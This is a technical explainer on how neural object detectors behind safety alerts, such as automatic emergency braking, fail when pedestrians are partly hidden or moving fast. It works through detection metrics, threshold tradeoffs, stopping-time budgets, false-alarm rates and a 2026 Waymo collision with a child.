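# Reliability of learned object detection for safety alerts when objects are partly hidden or moving fast

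## How a camera image becomes a hazard alert

Object detection means finding objects of given kinds in an image and marking where they are. Safety systems use it to find people and obstacles in camera images, and they warn someone or act when harm looks likely. Current systems detect objects with a neural network, a program whose numerical settings, called weights, come from fitting it to a large set of labelled images, so nobody can tell from the weights which scenes it will fail on.

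A hazard alert here means any output meant to prevent harm, whether a warning to a person or an automatic action such as braking. The main settings are automatic emergency braking in vehicles, person detection around machines such as excavators and forklifts, and video alarms that use a fixed camera to cover a building site or perimeter. The processing between lens and alert is much the same in all of them, but they differ in what moves and what happens after the alert. A car carries its camera towards the hazard and can brake within a fraction of a second, while after a video alarm a guard often has to look at a screen.

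### From light to alert, with one pedestrian

In this example, a car is travelling at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s). A person 1.8 m tall steps off the far kerb 36 m ahead, 6 m to the side of the car's path, and walks towards that path at 1.4 m/s. The car and the pedestrian will reach the same spot in 4.3 seconds. The figures that follow are plausible but illustrative, unless a source is given.

The process begins with exposure, when the camera collects light for perhaps 10 milliseconds, 30 times a second. *Pedestrian Detection*, by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, describes a vehicle camera for which the height of a 1.8 m person in pixels is about 1,800 divided by the distance in metres. The pedestrian at 36 m is therefore 50 pixels tall and, at average proportions, about 20 wide. During the exposure the person moves 14 mm, less than half a pixel, so the image is sharp. Latency is measured from when light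 reaches the sensor to when the output is available.

The image goes to the detector, a neural network that returns boxes, each with an object class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Most detectors in the widely deployed YOLO family produce these boxes by convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. One grid gives a high value on vertical edges, another on a certain texture. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, combining edges into larger patterns such as a leg or a wheel. The result is a feature map, a coarse grid with a list of numbers at each position. *Shallow Networks for High-Accuracy Road Object-Detection* (2016) explains that each position corresponds to one patch of the original image.

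The network then turns the numbers at each position into boxes. *Faster R-CNN* (2015), an early and influential design, places nine reference boxes at every position, in three sizes and three shapes. For each box, the network computes the probability that it contains an object and four numbers that shift and stretch the box to fit. About 2,400 positions give some 21,600 candidates, and a second stage classifies those most likely to contain an object. One-stage detectors such as YOLO skip the second stage and compute class and box together, and recent versions also drop the reference boxes.

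*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) gives the grid sizes for one of them, YOLOv8, on a 640 by 640 pixel image: 80 by 80 positions for small objects, 40 by 40 for medium ones and 20 by 20 for large ones. The total is 8,400 positions, the same as the number of raw candidates per image in the newer YOLO26. The pedestrian covers an area equal to about 16 cells of the finest grid, or one cell of the coarsest.

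*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR. Transformer detectors such as DETR relate every position in the feature map to every other. They have a fixed number of slots, called object queries, and fill each with one box or with "no object", using the whole image as context. Training pairs each real object with exactly one query, so the network learns to avoid duplicates and needs neither reference boxes nor the duplicate-removal step described below. Both convolutional and transformer detectors are current. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025), a review revised in September 2026, describes a YOLO27 family whose smaller detectors remain convolutional and whose larger ones use a transformer to produce the boxes. Sapkota and Karkee call the family's benchmark results preliminary.

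Speed is rarely the obstacle at this step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the developers' own paper, reports 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA T4 graphics processor, depending on model size. Such figures need some care because published times for YOLO detectors often exclude the time spent removing duplicate detections, according to *RF-DETR* (2025).

Nearly all the candidates are background and score close to zero. The system discards candidates that score below a set value, called the confidence threshold. Suppose three boxes around the pedestrian score 0.62, 0.55 and 0.31, and a box on a litter bin scores 0.34. A threshold of 0.4 leaves only the pedestrian boxes that scored 0.62 and 0.55.

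These two boxes mark the same person. Non-maximum suppression removes such duplicates by deleting any box that overlaps strongly with a higher-scoring one. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 20 by 50 pixels, one shifted 2 pixels sideways, share 900 square pixels out of 1,100, an IoU of 0.82. With a typical limit of 0.5, non-maximum suppression deletes the box scoring 0.55. Applying the score threshold before or after this step leaves the same boxes, because only a higher-scoring box can delete another. Jocher and colleagues note that most convolutional detectors still rely on non-maximum suppression, although theirs can run without it.

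A tracker then links detections of the same object across frames into a track, which has a position and velocity. The dominant approach is called tracking-by-detection (Adžemović, 2025, *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*). The tracker predicts where each known object will appear next and pairs the predictions with the new boxes. If it needs three matched frames to confirm a track, it confirms the pedestrian's about a tenth of a second after the pedestrian first appears. The pedestrian is then about 35 m away and moving towards the car's path at 1.4 m/s.

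The risk estimate compares that motion with the car's own. Here both arrive at the same place at the same time, so the remaining question is how much room the car needs. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, use a simple formula for automatic braking:

distance = v²/(2μg) + v·t + margin + vehicle offset

Here v is the speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, g the acceleration of gravity and t the processing time. At 30 km/h, with a cautious friction value of 0.3 and 0.4 seconds of processing, the car travels 4 m during processing and 12 m while braking, both rounded up. A margin of 2 m and an offset of 4 m from the rear axle to the front of the car make the total 22 m. If we ignore the metre or two between the camera and the rear axle, the car reaches the 22 m mark about 1.7 seconds after the pedestrian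 first appeared. The system might sound a warning at once and brake automatically if the predicted paths still cross as the car approaches that mark.

### Scoring a detector by hand

Testers measure a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around every real object. Under the rules of Dollár and colleagues, a detection is correct (a true positive) if its IoU with a labelled box exceeds 0.5. Matching starts with the highest-scoring detection, and each labelled box can match only once. Any unmatched detection is a false positive, while a miss, or false negative, is a labelled object that the system does not report.

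In an example image of four people, A and B are in plain view, a parked car covers part of C, and a van hides the lower 60 per cent of D. After non-maximum suppression, five boxes remain.

| Score | Where the box lies | IoU | Counts as | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | person A | 0.86 | true positive | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.81 | person B | 0.72 | true positive | 1.00 | 0.50 |
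| 0.64 | litter bin | 0 | false positive | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | person C | 0.58 | true positive | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | visible part of D | 0.40 | false positive | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. The miss rate is one minus recall. At a threshold of 0.4, four boxes remain and three are correct, so precision is 0.75. Three of the four people have a correct box, so recall is also 0.75. The last box fits the visible part of person D exactly, but the labelled box covers the whole person, including the hidden parts, so the detector's box counts as a false positive and D counts as a miss.

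Average precision (AP) summarises precision over all levels of recall. In the example, recall rises by 0.25 with each person found. The precision at each rise is 1.00, 1.00 and 0.75, and averaging these with a zero for D gives an AP of 0.69. The usual benchmark figure is stricter about how tightly boxes must fit. It is the mean of the APs at ten IoU limits, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. This convention comes from COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) also uses it. C's box fails from 0.60 upwards, B's from 0.75 and A's from 0.90, so the mean for the same five boxes falls to 0.36.

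Pedestrian benchmarks more often report the log-average miss rate, where lower is better. It averages the miss rate over nine permitted levels of false positives per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. TU Delft, which runs the EuroCity Persons benchmark, uses a geometric mean in its formula. With a single image, the first eight levels permit no false positives, so the threshold must stay above 0.64 and the miss rate is 0.5. The ninth level permits one false positive, so the threshold can fall to just above 0.30 and the miss rate is 0.25. The geometric mean of eight values of 0.5 and one of 0.25 is 0.46. Dollár and colleagues prefer this kind of measure for vehicles because a car can tolerate only a limited number of false positives per image, however many pedestrians are present.

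A false alarm is an alert raised when no hazard is present. A false positive, such as a litter bin detected as a person, causes a false alarm only if the tracker accepts it as a person and the risk estimate places it in the car's path.

### Moving the confidence threshold

Lowering the threshold can only add boxes, so misses fall or stay the same while false positives rise or stay the same. In the four-person image, a threshold of 0.7 gives two misses and no false positives. At 0.5, the litter bin is added as a false positive and no more people are detected. At 0.4, person C is detected, leaving one miss and one false positive. At 0.2, there are two false positives and person D still counts as missed.

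Real detectors behave similarly, even on easy cases. Feifel and colleagues tested 44 trained pedestrian detectors on street scenes containing 348 clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 m of the car, looking for a threshold at which each detector missed none of them. Seven detectors still missed one pedestrian each at a threshold of 0.01. Such low thresholds also produced many false detections. At the threshold that gave each detector its lowest miss rate, even the best detector produced 0.48 "ghost" boxes per image, meaning boxes unrelated to any pedestrian. At 30 frames a second, the tracker would have to reject about 14 ghosts every second. The work dates from 2022 and newer detectors may do better, but Feifel and colleagues' advice to set a separate threshold for each trained detector should still hold, because the right threshold varied widely even between training runs of the same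 design.

The right threshold for issuing an alert depends on the consequences of errors. Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, and a guard who gets false alarms all night will start to ignore them. Both problems are reasons to raise the threshold, but raising it also makes the system miss more hazards.

### Why a miss is silent

Later stages of the system can check a false positive because the detector has output a box. The tracker can drop a box that does not persist, and a second sensor can measure the distance to whatever is there. The detector attaches confidence scores only to boxes, so a missed object does not produce even a low score to act on. If the detector misses a pedestrian on an otherwise empty street, it outputs the same empty list as it would for a street with nobody on it.

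An object detector can miss a person without giving any warning, which Zimmermann and colleagues call a silent failure. They ran YOLOv8 on the COCO test images that contain people, with confidence and IoU thresholds of 0.5, and it found 64.3 per cent of the labelled people and missed the rest. COCO consists of general photographs, many with small or crowded figures, so this result does not give the miss rate of a braking system.

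A detector sometimes reports nothing because of how it is designed. In the street example, the threshold removed a box that scored 0.31. If that had been the only box on the pedestrian, the later steps would have received no box for the pedestrian. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) identify five mechanisms by which a detector can lose an object, each tied to the failure of a specific component. They found that the mechanisms differ significantly between benchmark images and images from robots. An engineer cannot tell from the final list of boxes alone which mechanism occurred, or whether any did.

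### Kinds of occlusion and of motion

The occlusion level is the percentage of an object hidden from the sensor by something else. Dollár and colleagues calculated it from two hand-drawn boxes, one around the whole person and one around the visible part. They called 1 to 35 per cent partial occlusion, 35 to 80 per cent heavy, and anything above 80 per cent full. Other benchmarks use different boundaries. An alert system will have to deal with occlusion in most of its work. In the traffic video that Dollár and colleagues labelled, about 70 per cent of pedestrians were partly or fully hidden in at least one frame and 19 per cent in every frame, usually with the lower body covered.

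The thing hiding a person also varies. Feifel and colleagues count people behind parked cars, signs or plants separately from people behind other people. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (2022) adds self-occlusion, in which a person's own body hides the parts a detector relies on. Someone whom most tests count as fully visible may therefore still be hard to detect.

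At an occlusion level of 100 per cent, no pixel of the person is visible, so no detector can find them in that image. The system then depends on the tracker's prediction from earlier frames or on a sensor in another position. Mud or a water drop on the lens is a different problem because it stays at the same place in the image while the scene moves, and it hides every object that passes behind it until somebody cleans the lens. It therefore belongs with sensor faults and needs its own check.

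Motion also causes two different problems, blurred images and wrong predictions. A cyclist crossing 20 m ahead at a steady 8 m/s moves about 13 pixels between frames and smears over 4 pixels during a 10-millisecond exposure. This blurs the image and leaves little time to respond, but after a few frames a tracker that assumes constant velocity predicts the cyclist's next position well. A child who stands at the kerb and then starts to run appears sharp in the image, but the tracker predicts the wrong position. If the child accelerates at 4 m/s², a forecast made while the child stood still is wrong by half a metre after half a second and by 2 m after a full second, which is enough to move the child from the kerb into the path of the car.

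## Setting the requirement: how soon and how reliably the alert must come

The pedestrian in the example above was in view from 36 m, which left the system 1.7 seconds before it had to brake. Someone who runs out from behind a parked car leaves far less time. An engineer can calculate the time available before choosing a detector, using the person's speed, the distance from where the person comes into view to the car's path, the car's speed and how hard it can brake.

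### The time budget for an emerging child

A child runs at 8 km/h (2.2 m/s) from behind a parked car and comes into view 1.5 m from the path of an approaching car. The child reaches that path in about 0.68 seconds. At 40 km/h, the approaching car covers 7.5 m in that time, and it needs 6.9 m to stop at a deceleration of 9 m/s². That leaves 0.6 m, which the car covers in about 0.06 seconds, or less than two frames at 30 frames a second. Exposure, detection, confirmation by the tracker and the build-up of brake force must all happen within that time.

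In general:

time left = d/u − v/(2a)

Here d is the distance from the hiding place to the car's path, u is the child's speed, v is the car's speed and a is the car's deceleration. At 30 km/h the result is 0.21 seconds.

The calculation assumes the worst timing, in which the car and the child would arrive together. If the car is further away, it has more room to stop, and if it is nearer, the child runs into its side. The calculation also assumes that the child runs straight towards the car's path at constant speed and that the brakes work at full strength once the delay is over. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) makes similar simplifications in a model of a car passing parked vehicles. The model covers only frontal collisions and assumes the hidden person takes the shortest route to the car's path, which is pessimistic but seems reasonable because many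 vehicles have rounded corners.

A deceleration of 9 m/s² is close to the best a car can do on dry asphalt. The last column of the table lowers this to 6 m/s², a plausible value for a wet road, and keeps everything else the same. A negative time means the car cannot stop soon enough even if the system responds instantly.

| Car's speed | Distance covered in 0.68 s | Stopping distance at 9 m/s² | Time left at 9 m/s² | Time left at 6 m/s² |
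|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 9.4 m | 10.7 m | −0.10 s | −0.48 s |
| 40 km/h | 7.5 m | 6.9 m | 0.06 s | −0.25 s |
| 30 km/h | 5.6 m | 3.9 m | 0.21 s | −0.02 s |
| 20 km/h | 3.8 m | 1.7 m | 0.37 s | 0.21 s |

Even with perfect detection, the car therefore cannot avoid the collision above about 44 km/h on the dry road or 29 km/h on the wet one. Braking above those speeds, or braking late, still reduces the impact speed. A car that starts at 40 km/h on the dry road and loses 0.3 seconds before braking hits the child at about 25 km/h.

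The time budget is even tighter because the child comes into view gradually. If the child appears 0.4 m wide to the camera and the detector needs to see half of that width, another 0.09 seconds pass before detection is possible. At 40 km/h, this delay alone exceeds the whole budget.

### Why a warning comes too late and a lower speed helps

A driver cannot respond to a warning in time in this situation. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) puts typical driver response times between 0.8 and 2.5 seconds, with a mean of 1.3 to 1.5 seconds, and the child reaches the car's path in 0.68 seconds. Part of the response time goes to moving the foot to the brake. In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), a computer model of human drivers braked about 0.2 seconds sooner when the delay for switching pedals was removed. That delay would use up nearly all the time left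 at 30 km/h.

Collisions between vehicles hidden from each other leave drivers a little more time, though often still too little. *I Know You Can't See Me* simulated 80 of these collisions, nearly all involving a left turn across oncoming traffic. The drivers had 1.65 seconds on average between both vehicles coming into view and the impact. After an average response time, they had 0.15 to 0.35 seconds left to brake or steer.

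For a warning to help a driver who responds in 1.4 seconds at 40 km/h on a dry road, the running child would have to come into view about 4.5 m from the car's path, even if the system added no delay. If the child comes into view 1.5 m from the path, only automatic braking or a lower approach speed can help. The same calculation applies to a forklift or an excavator, using that machine's speed and brakes.

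Lowering speed gains much more time than using a faster network. By Jocher and colleagues' figures, replacing the slowest version of YOLO26 with the fastest saves about 10 milliseconds and probably reduces accuracy somewhat. Slowing from 40 to 30 km/h gains 154 milliseconds.

Rearranging the formula gives the highest speed from which the car can still stop, v = 2a(d/u − t), where t is the total delay before full braking. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and the 1.5 m gap, that speed is 24 km/h. If the car steers half a metre further from the parked vehicles, this speed rises to 39 km/h. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* proposes a speed limit of this kind, which the car recalculates as it drives. The car will not slow down for a hiding place it fails to recognise, such as a gap between parked vehicles.

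*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) compared two planners, the software that chooses a car's speed and path, in a simulation where a pedestrian walked out from between two parked cars. The car whose planner allowed for hidden people detected the pedestrian at 6.5 m. The other car detected the pedestrian at 5 m, while still at its initial speed, and had to swerve, passing with 0.3 m to spare. The pedestrian walked at only 0.84 m/s, which was also the top speed that the first planner assumed for hidden pedestrians, so the result is weak evidence for how the planners would handle a child running more than twice as fast.

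Extra time helps automated drivers too. *OnCue* (2026) tested 45 situations with a hidden pedestrian, 166 with a cyclist and 80 with a vehicle, each with 1, 2 and 3 seconds to respond. The scene, the car's route and the contact point stayed the same, and only the hidden road user's movement changed. One planner, PDM-Closed, had far fewer collisions when it had longer to respond. A low collision count can mislead, because a car that arrives early may pass before the other road user gets there, so *OnCue* also reports whether the car braked and whether its response was safe.

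### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. A preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), covers what the agency had established by 3 March and draws on video from a school camera and the car. The car was going 17 mph (27 km/h) in daylight on a dry road. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The car braked but struck her near its front-right headlight, and she reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph (40 km/h), and a 15 mph (24 km/h) zone had ended about 12 m earlier.

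The NTSB account gives neither the moment of detection nor the speed at impact. Waymo gives both in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), where it says that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of the report Waymo had to file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, also lists 6 mph, but this is not independent confirmation because Waymo filed the report.

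Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). Koopman (2026), an emeritus professor who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that such models start when the child becomes visible, so they leave out whether a careful driver would already have slowed down among children and stopped cars at school drop-off time. He adds in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, partly to show what the child was doing before emerging.

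The car was traveling 8 mph below the speed limit. NTSB does not explain why, but the car had just turned left from a stop sign and may still have been speeding up.

Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of whether driving 2 mph slower would have prevented the collision. Under steady braking, the distance needed is proportional to the square of the starting speed minus the square of the final speed. Slowing from 17 mph to the impact speed of 6 mph takes 289 − 36 = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 225. By this estimate, a car doing 15 mph at the same distance from the child, with the same delay and brakes, would have stopped before reaching her. The 15 mph limit did not apply at that spot, and the estimate depends on an impact speed that investigators have not confirmed.

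In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car used appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. NHTSA says the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas NTSB describes an SUV in a queue at a stop sign. The police said she crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

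NHTSA later asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before contact and an explanation of the car's decisions, but the published text of Waymo's reply omits the answers. NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report of 9 November, mentions the NHTSA investigation but gives no outcome. The evidence so far doesn't show whether the detector responded as quickly as Waymo claims.

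### The false-alarm budget

A system that responds this quickly has little time to check what it has seen, so the requirement must also limit false alarms. That limit must be strict because real hazards are rare, and even infrequent false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose a system meets one true hazard in 1,000 hours and raises one false alarm every 100 hours. Even if it detects every hazard, it raises ten false alarms for each true alert, so only one alert in eleven is real. With one false alarm per 1,000 hours, half the alerts would be real, and with one per 10,000 hours, ten in eleven would be.

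One false alarm in 100 hours is already a demanding target for the software. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 10.8 million images in that time. Feifel and colleagues' best detector produced 0.48 ghost boxes per image. At that rate, the tracker and the risk estimate would receive about 5 million ghost boxes, and only one of them could cause an alert if the system is to meet the target.

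People respond less often to alarms that are often wrong, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In laboratory experiments by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), about 90 per cent of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine. Someone who did the same with the system above would respond to about one alert in eleven, and so ignore most of the real hazards that a perfect detector had found. Drivers facing a possible collision may behave differently from students at a laboratory task, so the proportion may not apply to them.

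False alarms can also do more damage than misses. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), 32 students used an imperfect automatic aid to monitor a system while doing a second task. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms made the students less ready to act on an alarm and less willing to trust the aid when it was silent, while misses seemed to affect only their trust in the aid when it was silent.

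Drivers can't ignore an alert that triggers automatic braking, so every false alarm causes a needless stop. At one false alarm per 100 hours, someone who drives an hour a day would have a needless stop about every three months. Automatic braking therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate than a warning light.

### A specimen requirement

The deadline for an alert must be measured from a defined starting point. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) notes that real traffic conflicts often have no clear moment from which to time a driver's response. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021), a driving simulator study, starts timing when a jaywalking pedestrian becomes visible and stops when the car reaches its lowest speed. A requirement for a detector must also define "visible" numerically. The specimen below starts timing when the occlusion level first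 falls to 50 per cent.

For the running child, 0.59 seconds then remain, in which a car at 20 km/h would cover 3.25 m. If full braking begins 0.25 seconds into that time, the car travels 1.4 m before braking and 1.7 m while braking, and stops about 0.15 m short. Confirming a track over three frames takes about 0.1 seconds. After that and the detector's processing, roughly 0.14 seconds remain for the brakes to build up force. The engineer must check that figure against the actual brakes and, if they are slower, lower the permitted speed.

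The limits on the two error rates depend on how much harm and disruption the operator will accept. At the rate assumed above, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each running 10 hours a day, would encounter ten hazards a day. If the system misses one encounter in 100, it will miss one hazard every ten days across the fleet. One false alarm per 10,000 hours means one needless stop a day across the fleet. An operator who finds either figure unacceptable must tighten the requirement before development starts, and must be able to test whether the system meets it.

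| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Function | Automatic emergency braking on streets with parked vehicles |
| Object | A person on foot, at least 1 m tall, moving at up to 8 km/h from a hiding place at least 1.5 m from the vehicle's path |
| Occlusion level | The system must respond once the occlusion level is 50 per cent or less; the clock starts when it first falls to 50 per cent |
| Speed range | 5 to 20 km/h on a dry road and 5 to 14 km/h on a wet one; the vehicle must keep within these limits when it passes such hiding places |
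| Deadline | Full braking within 0.25 seconds of the start of the clock |
| Permitted miss rate | At most 1 in 100 encounters; a response after the deadline counts as a miss |
| Permitted false alarms | At most 0.0001 per hour of operation, or one needless braking in 10,000 hours |
| Above the speed range | The same deadline applies; from 30 km/h on a dry road, the impact speed must not exceed 16 km/h |

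## How detectors fail on partly hidden objects

Under the requirement above, timing starts when half of the person is visible. At about that level of occlusion, detectors in published tests begin to miss many people. Occlusion causes these misses in several ways, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Scores below the threshold

A detector learns which patterns tend to appear together in a person, such as a head above shoulders with two legs below. When a parked car hides the legs, the person matches those patterns less well, so the confidence score drops. The detector may still produce a box in the right place, but the system discards it because the score is below the threshold.

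Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. A small YOLOv12 model trained on COCO missed 5.9 per cent of the pedestrians with no confidence threshold, 19.8 per cent at a threshold of 0.25, and 31.3 per cent at 0.5. About four fifths of the people it missed at 0.5 therefore had a matching box that the threshold removed. The threshold increased misses much more for partly hidden people. The miss rate for people with a hidden left knee was 13 percentage points higher than for people with a visible one with no threshold, and 40 points higher at 0.5.

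Removing the threshold would let through far more false positives, which these miss rates don't include, and some of the extra boxes match a person only by chance.

### Features of the object in front

Each position in a feature map is computed from a patch of the image that does not follow a person's outline. If a car bonnet covers a pedestrian's legs, the values at one position can mix information from the bonnet and the pedestrian.

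Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *DensePed-Lite* that when a person is partly hidden, the detector's fine and coarse grids can hold conflicting information. The finest grid may contain parts of the person's edges, the middle one broken shapes and the coarsest only background, and the network merges all three. The evidence for this is indirect. A module they designed to reconcile the grids raised AP at an IoU limit of 0.5 by 0.9 points on CityPersons, a set of 5,000 urban street images.

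A detector's confidence score can stay high when the object in front is of the same kind as the hidden one. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) tested Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt names, on simulated scenes with a target grocery item behind 3 to 12 others. With 12 items in front, fewer than 40 pixels of the target were visible in 88 per cent of scenes. The detector still reported the target in 91 per cent of those scenes, but its boxes were on the neighbouring items. Its average confidence was 0.40 whether there were 3 items in front or 12.

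Grounding DINO detected an object of the requested kind, so in one sense it made no error. But a system that treats a high score as proof of a clear view will be wrong. If one pedestrian stands behind another, a score of 0.9 may apply only to the one in front.

### Boxes around the wrong area

Datasets differ in how they label partly hidden objects. COCO's boxes enclose only the visible part, while annotators for CityPersons and EuroCity Persons estimate where the whole body would be. A detector trained on COCO therefore tends to draw a box around the visible part, and a test with whole-body labels may count that box as wrong, as happened with person D in the scoring example.

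This probably accounts for part of the gap that Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured. With no threshold, the COCO-trained YOLOv12 missed people with a hidden left ankle 13.2 points more often than others. After further training on CityPersons, the gap fell to 2.9 points. The extra training also taught the model more about pedestrians in general, so the labels may not account for all of the change.

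A short box can also make the risk estimate wrong, because many camera systems work out distance from the height of the box. With the camera described earlier, a 1.8 m person at 20 m is 90 pixels tall. A box around only the upper 60 per cent is 54 pixels tall, which would place the person at 33 m.

Detectors trained on whole-body labels usually estimate the hidden part well. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv8x, the largest model in its family, on KITTI, a set of street images from Germany. The median box had almost exactly the labelled height at every occlusion level. But 15 per cent of the boxes on largely hidden pedestrians were more than a tenth too short, compared with 1 per cent for visible ones. These figures cover only boxes whose overlap with the label (IoU) was at least 0.5, so they leave out the worst estimates, which count as misses.

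### Non-maximum suppression in a crowd

Non-maximum suppression can delete a correct detection when one person partly hides another. Suppose two people stand about 36 m from the camera, one just behind the other and 22 cm to the side. The detector finds both and draws a box of 20 by 50 pixels around each, with scores of 0.90 for the front person and 0.70 for the rear one. The boxes are offset horizontally by 6 pixels, so they share 14 × 50 = 700 of the 1,300 square pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.54. Because this is above the limit of 0.5, non-maximum suppression deletes the lower-scoring box, which is the rear person's.

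For two boxes of equal size:

IoU = (w − s)/(w + s)

If two boxes of width w are offset sideways by a distance s, their IoU exceeds 0.5 whenever s is less than a third of w, which means that the front box covers more than two thirds of the rear one. The detector then discards the lower-scoring box, even if it is accurate.

Raising the limit to 0.7 would keep the rear person's box. It would also keep a duplicate box on the front person, 4 pixels to one side of the better box, because the IoU of those two boxes is 0.67. The system would then report a person who does not exist. No single limit would both keep the rear person's box and remove the duplicate.

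This error is less likely to affect a child next to an adult. At the same distance and with the same proportions, a 1 m child's box has 31 per cent of the area of a 1.8 m adult's box. Their IoU therefore cannot exceed 0.31, which is too low for suppression to delete either box. When suppression does delete the box of someone in a group, the car may still brake for the person in front. The error becomes dangerous if the person behind walks off in another direction, because the tracker has no track for that person.

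Wang and colleagues also point out that a visible head can be enough for a confident "person" score even when the position of the rest of the body is uncertain. Non-maximum suppression chooses between overlapping boxes by score alone, so it can keep a badly placed box and delete a better one.

### Few heavily hidden people in training and selection

Detectors are trained on many more visible people than hidden ones. For *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, Gilroy and colleagues sorted KITTI images by occlusion label and obtained 1,669 fully visible pedestrians, 236 partly occluded and 208 that the annotators marked as difficult to see.

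Developers often exclude the hardest cases as well. The usual CityPersons score covers the "reasonable" subset, which contains people at least 50 pixels tall with no more than 35 per cent of the body hidden. Feifel and colleagues saved several versions of each detector during training and kept the one that scored best on this subset, so heavily hidden people did not affect the choice. They also show that the subset leaves out some people standing directly in front of the car.

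### Detection rates at different occlusion levels

Gilroy and colleagues measured how detection changes with occlusion. They collected 724 images of 820 people, with occlusion from 0 to 99 per cent and at least 55 people in every ten-point band. Some people stood behind real objects, and the team pasted objects over others in the images. To calculate each person's occlusion level, they located the joints, outlined the visible body and added up the visible parts' shares of the body's surface, based on the proportions doctors use to assess burns.

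One study tested seven detectors trained on COCO. Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and R-FCN work in two stages, while SSD, SSDlite and RetinaNet work in one. CenterNet locates the centre of an object and then estimates its size. For most of the detectors, correct detections fell markedly when more than 50 per cent of an object was hidden. RetinaNet's began to fall at about 30 per cent.

SSD and SSDlite still found nearly everyone at occlusion levels up to 60 per cent, but they produced roughly 100 times as many false positives as Faster R-CNN and R-FCN. In one image of a partly hidden pedestrian, Faster R-CNN returned four boxes, and the correct one scored 0.88. SSD returned 84, and the correct one scored about 0.2, so a threshold of 0.4 would have removed it.

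SSDlite nevertheless had the second-best average precision (AP), 0.46, behind CenterNet at 0.53. False positives that score lower than the correct boxes barely reduce AP, so anyone choosing a detector for an alert also needs to know how many false positives it produces at the intended threshold.

The team also separated the 568 people with a visible head from the 252 without one and ran three of the detectors on both groups. Performance fell as occlusion increased in both, so a visible head was not enough to prevent the decline.

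In a band of only 55 people, a detection rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the 50 per cent turning point is approximate. The results are a historical baseline because all seven designs date from before 2020.

More recent detectors still miss more people as occlusion increases. In the KITTI test by Onyenweaku and colleagues, YOLOv8x missed 3 per cent of visible pedestrians, 10 per cent of partly hidden ones and 27 per cent of largely hidden ones. It was trained on other images from the same dataset, so the test was easier than most real deployments. KITTI-trained versions had an average AP of 0.45 on 350 street images from Lagos, compared with 0.88 on KITTI, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

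Wang and colleagues compared newer designs on CrowdHuman, a set of crowded images averaging 23 people each. The smallest models from seven YOLO generations, including YOLO26, found between 65.8 and 67.8 per cent of the people, and a larger YOLO11 model found 71.9 per cent. Two transformer detectors, D-FINE-N and RT-DETR-R18, found 68.2 and 70.4 per cent. Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015, found 68.0 per cent. The smallest YOLO26 model needed about 2 per cent of Faster R-CNN's computation, so the newer small models have mainly reduced the computation needed to detect people in crowds.

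These CrowdHuman results combine all occlusion levels, as is common. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion-Aware Image and Video Perception for Vulnerable Road User Detection*, reviewed 96 studies and found many claims about deployment hard to assess because the papers gave no results for specific occlusion levels. Sapkota and Karkee likewise call for benchmarks that report each level separately.

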